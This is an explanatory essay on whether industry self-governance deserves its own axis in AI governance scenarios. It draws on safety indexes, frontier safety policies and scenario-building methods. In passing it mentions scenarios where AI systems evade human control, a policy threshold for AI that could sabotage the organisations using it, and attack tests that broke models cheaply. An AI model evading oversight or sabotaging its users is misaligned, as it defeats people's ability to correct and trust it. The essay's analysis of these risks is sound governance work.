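# Industry self-governance as a separate axis in AI governance scenarios

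## How AI scenarios represent governance, and where industry conduct fits

Industry self-governance in artificial intelligence is the set of limits that AI developers place on their own work, alone or together, when no law requires them to. For example, a company may hold back a model until it passes the company's own safety tests. People who write scenarios about the future of AI can either represent such conduct separately from government action, or treat it as a consequence of government action and leave it out of the framework.

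Whether industry conduct gets its own axis affects which futures a planner considers. If a set of scenarios has a single governance axis, running from weak to strong, a world with strict laws and careless companies will probably land somewhere in the middle. So will a world with hardly any laws and careful companies, even though a regulator would want to act quite differently in the two.

### Scenario axes

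A scenario is a structured story about one way the future could go. It isn't a forecast, and scenario writers often decline to attach probabilities. They want a small set of stories that differ in the ways that matter, so that someone can ask how a policy would do in each.

Scenarios are usually built from axes. An axis is an uncertain factor that ranges between two contrasting outcomes and distinguishes one scenario from another. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide for British civil servants, explains how to find one. Participants list the forces that could change their field and map them by importance and certainty. Important, fairly certain forces need action now, while unimportant, uncertain ones only need monitoring. Forces that are both important and highly uncertain become candidates for an axis, and participants describe two opposite ways each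 could play out. The two outcomes don't have to be one good and one bad.

Crossing two axes gives four worlds. The worksheet for this exercise, the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* (2024), has an example from public health. One axis runs from a short pandemic, with decisive responses and a fast vaccine, to a long one that keeps coming back. The other runs from cross-border collaboration to insularity and nationalism. All four combinations are imaginable. Countries could turn inward and still get a vaccine quickly, or work together and still face a virus that returns every winter. (One might suspect that collaboration speeds up vaccines, so the two axes probably lean on each other a little.)

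Scenario writers require the two factors they cross to be independent, as well as important and uncertain. If the factors always move together, two of the four worlds are nearly empty, and the other two could have come from a single axis. The consultancy blog Serious Insights describes an example from work for the University System of Georgia. The candidate uncertainties included degrees versus portfolios, scheduled versus just-in-time teaching, and standardised tests versus demonstrations of skill. These turned out to be proxies for one another, so crossing any two would have produced four versions of much the same future.

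Full independence between axes is rare, though, and working scenario sets manage without it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios published in June 2026, separates AI adoption from its effect on jobs, which the office's 2023 set had treated as part of adoption. The change followed peer reviewers' comments and was meant to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what that use does to employment. The two are clearly related, but two of the new scenarios both score 4 out of 5 for adoption while scoring 2 and 5 for labour displacement, a difference that a merged axis could not show.

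The drawback of splitting is that each new two-ended axis doubles the number of possible worlds. The 2023 set had five axes, which gave 32 combinations of extremes. Checking every outcome against every other eliminated the combinations that made no sense and left 13, from which experts chose five by vote. A sixth axis would have raised the starting number to 64. Anyone who proposes a separate axis for private restraint should therefore explain what it adds, and a numerical test of independence can be part of that explanation.

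### Public and private restraint

State governance here means binding rules on AI developers that public authorities make and enforce, and the authorities' capacity to do so. The European Union's AI Act, for example, is mandatory in every member state, has a central AI Office, and carries large fines. The definition includes capacity because a statute restrains developers very little if regulators lack the staff to enforce it.

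State pressure is wider than state governance. It covers whatever a government does or credibly threatens to do to developers, including threats that never become law. For example, a minister might tell developers that a bill will follow unless they publish their safety tests. If they publish and the minister drops the bill, that counts as state pressure but not state governance.

Private governance is restraint on AI developers that comes from companies, industry bodies, insurers, investors or customers rather than from law. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a developer until outside experts have tested its model. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, the policy analyst Dean Ball uses a broader definition that covers all governing activity outside formal governments. Ball also stresses that academics, non-profits and others can take part, so private governance of AI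 does not mean governance by the industry.

Industry self-governance is narrower than private governance because it covers only the limits that developers set for themselves. It includes a company's own rule about when to release a model, but not a condition set by its insurer. The candidate for a second axis is private governance as a whole, because an insurer's condition also restrains a developer and no public authority imposes it.

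Private governance and government regulation overlap. Ball points out that insurance is both a mechanism of private governance and a heavily regulated industry, so an insurer's demands can stem from law. This overlap matters a good deal to whether private restraint exists independently of government.

Private governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could come from four main sources:

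- Developers can publish frontier safety policies, documents that say which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and then keep to them.
- Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up themselves, can agree on common practices and press members to follow them.
- Insurers can charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it at all.
- Investors can make their money or their votes depend on how a company handles risk.

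### Who sets the limits, and how strict they are

When people treat governance as a single axis, they are often asking both who sets the limits on developers and how strict those limits are.

To illustrate the difference, suppose someone scores the strength of state governance and of private governance from 0 to 10 in each of four worlds.

| World | State | Private | State minus private | State plus private |
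|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict laws, strict private limits | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Strict laws, lax private limits | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Lax laws, strict private limits | 2 | 8 | −6 | 10 |
| Lax laws, lax private limits | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A line from "state-led" to "industry-led" is roughly the difference between the two scores. On that line the first and last worlds sit at the same point, since neither side leads in either of them. But a developer in the first world faces two demanding sets of limits, and a developer in the last faces almost none. A line from "weak" to "strong" is closer to the sum. It separates those two worlds and then puts the middle two together at 10. Only two lines that each measure strength keep all four apart. (The sum is crude, of course. If the law and a company's policy both require the same test, the developer runs it once.)

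I think the middle two worlds should be kept separate even if their total restraint is the same, because restraint from different sources behaves differently over time.

A company's leadership can change its policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind competitors, whereas a law binds every developer in its territory and takes years to change.

Ball bases a case for private governance on this contrast. Governments can seize property and imprison people, so societies constrain them with procedures that make their rules predictable and slow. Private bodies lack these powers and can experiment more freely. Ball thinks AI governance needs that freedom while nobody knows how to measure the safety or reliability of AI systems. But rules that are easy to improve are also easy to drop, so one can accept that private bodies are freer to experiment without accepting that they should govern AI. Ball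 acknowledges that trusting the field to help govern itself is risky, and wants transparency rules and government oversight alongside it.

### Three published frameworks

The six axes of AI Scenarios 2030 are capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. None of them is industry self-governance. The Government Office for Science also deliberately leaves out UK government policy, because civil servants are meant to test policies against the scenarios, which wouldn't work if the scenarios already contained the policies.

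That reason doesn't apply to companies. For a British official, whether American developers keep to their own safety policies is an external condition, much like the pace of technical progress. That would change only if developers' conduct followed government policy so closely that nobody could vary the policy while holding the conduct fixed.

Company conduct appears in scattered places in the set. The security axis runs from AI systems that evade human control to systems that act as intended, so it measures a result. In Transformation Economy, security scores 4 out of 5 and deployment typically comes with appropriate assurances, but the narrative doesn't specify whether laws, insurers or the developers themselves required them. In Take-Off, the leading US companies have merged into a partnership with their government, and safety gives way to an arms race with China. The state is deeply involved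 there but restraint is weak, so who governs AI and how strictly they do it can vary separately. Universal support for industry safety standards is listed elsewhere as an example of a shock, an event that is not expected to happen, so industry conduct is not treated as a factor with two plausible ends.

The political scientist Daniel Schiff comes closer in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026), which sets out five dimensions, two of which bear directly on industry conduct. One runs from robust to minimalistic monitoring and enforcement, and the other from private leadership to shared control. Schiff notes that the enforcement dimension is closely tied to the old debate between self-regulation and government regulation, but deliberately separates strictness from that debate to examine it on its own.

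Schiff's framework keeps the two questions apart, but it has a single dimension for who leads and no separate measure of how strong private restraint is. The far end of that dimension is shared control, which means a say for the public, civil society and the groups that AI affects, rather than state control. A regime run by a government agency with little public input therefore has no obvious place on it. Schiff's entry for aviation reads as government-led with significant private involvement, which matches neither end.

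Schiff also warns that the dimensions are not all orthogonal, so a position on one can help predict a position on another. The chapter's own comparisons partly support this. Aviation is government-led and has robust enforcement. The private sector dominates organic food labelling, where monitoring is thin and enforcement inconsistent. Climate agreements combine shared control with minimal enforcement, and open-source software relies on community norms with no formal enforcement. None of the four pairs private dominance with robust enforcement. A sceptic about a second axis would expect this pattern, although four illustrative cases can't establish that the pairing never occurs.

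The third framework, *The future of AI* by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, does not include governance in its headline axes. Its five scenarios are based on two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. Nine yes-or-no parameters underlie these variables. The think tank first picked 25 parameters for their relevance to high-stakes decisions, then kept the nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. One is whether there is a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China. Another is whether technical guardrails are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.

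The authors also considered a parameter about company restraint but set it aside as an "upstream" driver. It described a leading developer crossing a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the required safeguards in place, which in theory should force a pause. They were very unsure whether the company would find a way to carry on, and thought that if it did stop, the main effects would be on who leads the field and on the odds of a treaty. Leaving the parameter out is a reasonable way to keep the list short. However, large uncertainty about whether a company will honour its own policy is normally a reason to include an axis, and effects on the whole field of developers are not small.

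Industry conduct reappears in the stories. In one ending, a fictional company called OmniAI, known for giving its models away, withholds the software that turns its newest model into a reliable agent, and it adds guardrails against malicious modification. Governments, which like open models for public services, decline to regulate. Outsiders break the guardrails within months, a wave of automated hacking follows, and the US, the EU and China hastily ban open publication of large models. This world briefly combines real private restraint with weak state governance. But the combination is only one stage of the plot, and there is no companion story in which OmniAI releases everything at once or in which its safeguards hold.

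### Two positions on a second axis

The case for a separate axis starts with the reasons that developers, insurers and investors have of their own to limit risk, such as lawsuits, lost customers, or a sincere fear of what the technology could do. These reasons need not depend on when legislatures act. If so, a world could plausibly have strong private governance and weak state governance, or the reverse, and a planner who uses a single governance axis will never test a policy against such a world. Private governance may also shape public governance. Ball suggests that government might end up writing into law the best practices discovered through self-governance.

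The opposing position, the dependence claim, holds that private governance rises and falls with state pressure and so adds nothing as a separate axis. On this view, developers write safety policies when they expect regulation and neglect them when the threat recedes. The claim is harder to refute than it looks, because state pressure includes the threat of regulation as well as existing law. Companies in a country with no AI statute may be careful precisely because they fear one. Someone who scores only the laws would classify that case as a mixed world, though it fits the dependence claim. Better evidence against the claim would be private restraint that persists where governments neither regulate nor threaten to, or that stays weak while governments press hard.

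## When a second governance axis adds information, and how to score it

Even if the dependence claim is mostly true and private governance follows state pressure in most futures, a second axis could be useful because planners need to know how common the exceptions are and how much damage they would do. A separate axis is worth adding if it meets three conditions.

A second axis for private governance adds information only if private governance can still vary once the planner has fixed the level of state governance. Suppose a planner assumes that no country will regulate frontier AI before 2030. The second axis adds information if developers in that world could plausibly turn out either careful or careless, but not if everyone would expect them to be careless.

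That variation also has to change what happens or what a policymaker should do about it. For example, developers use different names for their safety policies, but that difference doesn't justify a separate axis.

Finally, someone outside the companies must be able to observe the variation. Planners use scenarios partly to work out which world they are heading into, and an axis nobody can score won't help with that. This condition is probably the hardest to meet, because developers control most of the evidence about their own conduct.

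### How much correlation is too much?

A second governance axis can add information even when it is correlated with the first, though scenario writers prefer independent axes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the state is strong with probability 0.4. In Case A, private governance is strong with probability 0.8 under a strong state and 0.3 under a weak one. In Case B, it follows the state much more closely, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

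| World | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state, strong private | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 |
| Strong state, weak private | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| Weak state, strong private | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Weak state, weak private | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| Both mixed worlds together | 0.26 | 0.05 |

To get the correlation, take the probability that both are strong, subtract what it would be if they were independent, and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. Private governance is strong with total probability 0.50 in Case A and 0.41 in Case B, so:

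- Case A: (0.32 − 0.4 × 0.50) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.12 / 0.245 ≈ 0.49
- Case B: (0.38 − 0.4 × 0.41) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.41 × 0.59) = 0.216 / 0.241 ≈ 0.90

The planner can ask more directly how much they learn about private governance from knowing the state. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. For an event with probability p, entropy equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

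In Case A, the probability of private governance is initially 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the planner learns that the state is strong, the probability rises to 0.8 and the entropy falls to 0.72. If the state is weak, the probability falls to 0.3 and the entropy is 0.88. The average is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.88 ≈ 0.82 bits, so knowing the state removes only about 18% of the uncertainty, even though most social scientists would consider the correlation of 0.49 high.

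In Case B, learning how the state turns out reduces the entropy from 0.98 bits to 0.29, whichever the outcome. That removes about 71% of the uncertainty, so a single axis gives the planner most of the information.

Even so, worlds with a 5% probability can matter if their harm is large. Suppose the mixed worlds in Case B lead to 100 units of harm on average and the others to 3. The mixed worlds then contribute 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of expected harm, and the others contribute 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. A planner who ignored the mixed worlds because they are unlikely would leave out nearly two-thirds of the expected harm.

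The value of the extra axis also depends on the decision. For example, a regulator in a weak-state world might be deciding whether to spend 10 units on a public testing laboratory. The laboratory prevents 30 units of harm if developers are careless but only 4 if they are careful, since careful developers already run most of the tests. If the regulator doesn't know which they are, it should build the laboratory. If it knew they were careful, it would skip the laboratory and save 6 units. Developers are careful in 30% of weak-state worlds in Case A, so knowing which they are is worth 1.8 units on average. In Case B it is worth 0.3. If the laboratory prevented 12 units of harm even with careful developers, the regulator would build it either way, and knowing would be worth nothing for this decision, however much private governance varied.

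A correlation between the axes doesn't show that state governance causes private governance. A frightening accident could lead legislators to pass laws and, separately, lead developers to slow down. Companies can also influence the state, as when a legislature writes an existing industry practice into law. The cause matters when someone uses the scenarios to choose a policy. Suppose the legislature in a weak-state world in Case A passes strict, well-enforced laws. If such laws cause private restraint, the chance of strong private governance rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If public alarm causes both and the laws pass without any alarm, the chance stays at 0.3. The correlation is 0.49 under both explanations.

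A low correlation between laws and private restraint can also mislead. The mere threat of a law may keep developers careful, so state pressure can cause restraint even without a law being passed. Only a history of who acted first, and why, can show whether it did.

### Grading companies: the AI Safety Index

To place the real world on a private governance axis, someone has to score it. A broad attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

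- Risk assessment (6 indicators) looks at tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders check them.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) examines the published frontier safety policies.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) looks at legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
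- Information sharing (10) includes technical transparency, voluntary pledges, incident reporting and lobbying on safety laws.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew. The grading scales were absolute, but the experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they chose. Each domain score is the unweighted average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores, with an A+ worth 4.3 and an F worth 0. The earlier scores below come from the Winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

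| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D− | D |
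| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

(The Summer edition's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table gives a C, which fits the score. OpenAI's apparent fall from C+ to C is a change of 0.03.)

Anthropic and xAI operate under the same federal government, yet their scores differ by two full grade points, so federal policy evidently doesn't determine how an individual developer behaves. This is only limited evidence for a second axis, because the grades compare companies in the present and the axis is supposed to describe differences between futures. If every future had the same proportions of careful and careless companies, private governance as a whole would never vary. The spread shows only that it could vary, for instance if careless companies came to dominate the market.

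The Future of Life Institute concludes that the published safety frameworks have "weak teeth". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, and updated them as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. But the frameworks rarely give numerical thresholds, and they often lack independent audits or a clear account of who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its own Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. One reviewer judged xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because the framework names nobody with authority to act on them. The review panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities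 grow* (2026) presents this as the voluntary system starting to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

The index has some gaps as a score for private governance. It grades developers, so pressure from an insurer or investor registers only if it changes what a developer does. The institute also can't verify most company statements and has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. This difficulty may explain part of xAI's fall, since xAI returned the survey for earlier editions but not for this one.

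### Rating the whole voluntary system

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity: Six Dimensions of Strain in Current AI Governance* (Rost, April 2026) rates voluntary commitments as a single arrangement instead of grading each company. It covers the pledges that developers made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, along with the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The six dimensions come from political theory.

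| Dimension | Question | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement justify its decisions in terms that people subject to them could accept? | Failing | Developers define the risks and judge their own results |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Failing | Developers report on themselves and nobody outside verifies it |
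| Corrigibility | Can anyone outside correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Developers have delayed releases themselves, but no institution can make them |
| Non-domination | Can affected people contest decisions? | Failing | Developers revise their commitments unilaterally |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Strained | Developers choose the scope of their own policies, and California has only partly filled the gap |
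| Institutional resilience | Does something take over if one part fails? | Failing | Nothing outside a company replaces its internal safety governance |

Rost put the same six questions to six arrangements, including the EU AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI, and used written indicators to rate each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. On accountability, an arrangement fails if no information reaches outsiders, if no competent body can demand an explanation, or if nobody can impose consequences. Rost judges that voluntary commitments meet none of these three requirements, and cites Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in May 2025, when no outside body could object or require a justification. Medical AI regulation is rated strained on one question and failing on none.

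One analyst made all these judgements, and Rost asks for independent raters to repeat the exercise. The paper notes that a reasonable reviewer could lower the corrigibility rating to failing, or decide that subsidiarity doesn't apply to fully private arrangements.

The ratings assess how the arrangement is designed, not how well anyone carries it out, so planners should be careful about reading them as a measure of weak restraint. Some dimensions also count against private governance almost by definition. Under Rost's indicators, legitimacy fails when private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation, so an industry that stopped every dangerous release would still fail on legitimacy if it answered to nobody outside itself. Accountability, corrigibility and resilience are more useful for an axis that measures strength, because private bodies could improve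 on them. For example, an insurer could demand test results, question a developer's answers and withdraw cover, which would supply all three parts of accountability without a new law.

### Combining developers into one score

A planner has to place a whole industry at one point on the axis, and that point can depend on how they combine the developers' scores. Take five imaginary developers that score 80, 75, 70, 40 and 20 out of 100, with market shares of 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5%. Their mean score is 57 and their minimum is 20. Weighted by market share, the score is 28 + 22.5 + 14 + 4 + 1 = 69.5. A planner who used the weighted score could call this industry fairly careful, while one who used the minimum could call it reckless.

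The three figures also respond differently when a company changes:

| Way of combining | Starting score | Weakest developer rises from 20 to 50 | Strongest developer falls from 80 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57 | 63 | 51 |
| Minimum | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Weighted by market share | 69.5 | 71 | 59 |

The minimum suits risks of deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and it doesn't matter that four other companies would have refused. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reports that two of four leading models withstood its attacks while each of the others broke for under $300. (The minimum should cover only models capable enough to do the damage. A weak model with no safeguards is no use to an attacker.)

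Weighting by market share suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or leaks of personal data. If 35% of users rely on the most careful developer, its care protects 35% of them.

The mean is the easiest figure to calculate, but it probably fits the fewest risks. It is appropriate when each developer is about equally likely to cause an accident, however many customers it has. For example, a company might lose control of an experimental model before selling it to anyone, and market share would be a poor measure of that risk. If the danger rises steeply with capability, the planner should instead weight developers by capability or look mainly at the leader.

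The choice also matters with real scores. Among the eight companies in both recent editions of the AI Safety Index, the mean fell from 1.56 to 1.39 between the winter and the summer, and the minimum fell from 0.98 to 0.47. The average of the top three barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.32. Over those six months, someone worried about misuse would see a sharp decline in the minimum, while the top-three average would look stable to someone worried about everyday harms to most users. Some of the change may come from the method, since the institute added two indicators on current harms and one expert.

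### Documents, conduct and legal duties

Documents are easy to collect and compare, but scoring them does not measure conduct. Counting the developers that have a framework would be too crude, because frameworks differ in their thresholds, in how often developers test, and in the safeguards they promise (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed assessment, scoring twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

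These scores measure companies' promises, as the paper acknowledges. A company with careful habits and a vague policy will score too low, and a company that breaks detailed promises will score too high. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently.

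Companies can rank differently depending on the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. On AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers conduct and research, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. In the AI Safety Index, scores for the two kinds of evidence are closer. Its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have run. Of the five companies with published frameworks, three (Anthropic, Meta and xAI) scored one grade step lower there than on their frameworks, and Google DeepMind scored one step higher.

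Documents can also change after they are scored. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the two versions and counted 86 material changes. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and 26 were additions. Across the revisions for which developers published some account of their changes, those accounts missed 64% of the material changes on a strict reading. Language models did most of the coding, and no human coded independently of the author. A score should therefore name the version it applies to, and planners shouldn't rely on companies to announce changes that make it out of date.

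Another mistake is to count legal compliance as voluntary restraint. The AI Safety Index lists signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI under "Voluntary Cooperation". Signing is optional, but the code is a way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The index also notes that the marks of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. The problem is growing. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, so publication there no longer shows much about a company's motives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A researcher who counts auditors after that deadline could easily mistake them for private governance.

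This fault matters a lot for the dependence claim. If a law forces a careless company's conduct up from 20 to 60 and the scorer credits all 60 to the company, the scoring itself creates a positive correlation between private and state governance.

Counting only what a company does beyond the law avoids that error but creates the opposite one. Suppose a company's conduct stays at 70 while the legal minimum rises from 20 to 60. Its voluntary surplus falls from 50 to 10, so strong laws seem to drive out private restraint even though the company has changed nothing. The planner wants to know how the company would behave if the law disappeared. Nobody can observe that directly, but a scorer can record whether a practice began before any law or threat of one, and whether the company follows it where the law doesn't apply.

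### Cheaper alternatives to a full axis

A planner who doubts that private governance meets the three conditions can still include it as a sub-variable, a detail that every scenario must specify but that doesn't generate new scenarios. In a scenario with well-tested AI, for instance, the writer would have to state who required the testing. This adds a paragraph to each scenario. The drawback is that each scenario gets only one answer, so nobody can compare two scenarios that have the same laws but different company conduct.

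Another option is to split only the weak-state worlds, into those with careful developers and those with careless ones. In a five-axis set that includes state governance, this gives 48 combinations instead of the 64 from a full sixth axis, because only half of the original 32 have a weak state.

The branch makes most sense if strong states make strong private governance likely and weak states leave it uncertain. For example, combining the 0.95 from Case B with the 0.3 from Case A leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty under a strong state and 0.88 under a weak one, so most of the variation is in the weak-state worlds. In Case A, the figures are 0.72 and 0.88, so the planner would need another reason to split only one side.

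One such reason is that strict law might hold every company to a minimum standard, so that private conduct matters less. That works for laws that spell out what developers must do. But California's law, as Stelling and colleagues point out, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so what the state can enforce depends partly on what the company chose to write. A careless developer with a vague framework could face an active regulator and still have few specific promises to break. A planner who used the branch would leave that scenario out.

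## Company commitments and frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a commitment that the developer itself writes, interprets and can change. The developer sets the thresholds, tests and safeguards, then decides internally whether to go ahead with a model and publishes part of its reasoning. The policy restrains the developer less when these steps leave it more discretion.

### The steps of a policy

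Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a doubled one.

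OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, the framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could, without additional safeguards, cause severe harm.

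Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can take a lot of judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models and progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers expected as well as observed progress, but an outsider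 could hardly have worked out from the policy when the threshold was crossed.

Crossing the research threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment, and publish the findings with outside review. The policy also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. For example, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

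OpenAI more clearly makes safeguards a condition for going ahead. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work. Without that, two executives could interpret "sufficiently" quite differently.

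At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. If the case for continuing relies heavily on other developers posing the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the internal safety group, according to the AI Safety Index. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before wide deployment, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin and notes that it relies on internal judgement. At all three companies, the people who approve a model work for its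 developer or sit on bodies within the developer's governance structure.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must disclose that it has made redactions. OpenAI has promised reports on both capabilities and safeguards. Published reports can still omit the most useful evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Because this reason is plausible on safety grounds as well as commercial ones, such redactions are hard for outsiders to challenge.

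All three companies can change their policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, which the board must approve in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text and a list of changes by the day the new version takes effect. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google has published four versions since May 2024, the latest without a press release. OpenAI's current framework replaced an earlier one in April 2025.

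Frequent revision can be reasonable, since early thresholds were often crude, but a company can also redefine a threshold as it approaches it. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that its research threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research while other factors held overall progress steady. Four months later, it declared the threshold met despite the narrower definition.

### When a competitor goes ahead

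The policies are weakest when a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards. In that case, OpenAI may "adjust" its own requirements, according to the news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Its framework requires OpenAI to confirm the rival's release, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's position is less specific. ConductAtlas summarises it as the view that security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

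Anthropic's policy covers three situations involving competitors. The table below adds a fourth, which the policy does not address. "Highly capable" means past the research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
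| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has inadequate safeguards | No specific commitment |

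In the last situation, which is the most worrying because a careless competitor is nearby, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" but hasn't promised to. The first two commitments depend on clear or strong evidence about companies that reveal little about themselves, so Anthropic could often conclude in good faith that neither applied.

Conditional promises can also lead all developers to hold back or all to release. For example, three developers might each be willing to hold back a dangerous model as long as the other two do. If all three hold back, none has a reason to release, but if one releases, the other two no longer have to wait and soon release too. Both outcomes are stable under the same laws, so private restraint could vary a lot while state governance stays fixed, as it must be able to do to count as a second axis.

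### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main promise did not depend on what its competitors did. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the stronger safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't introduce those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

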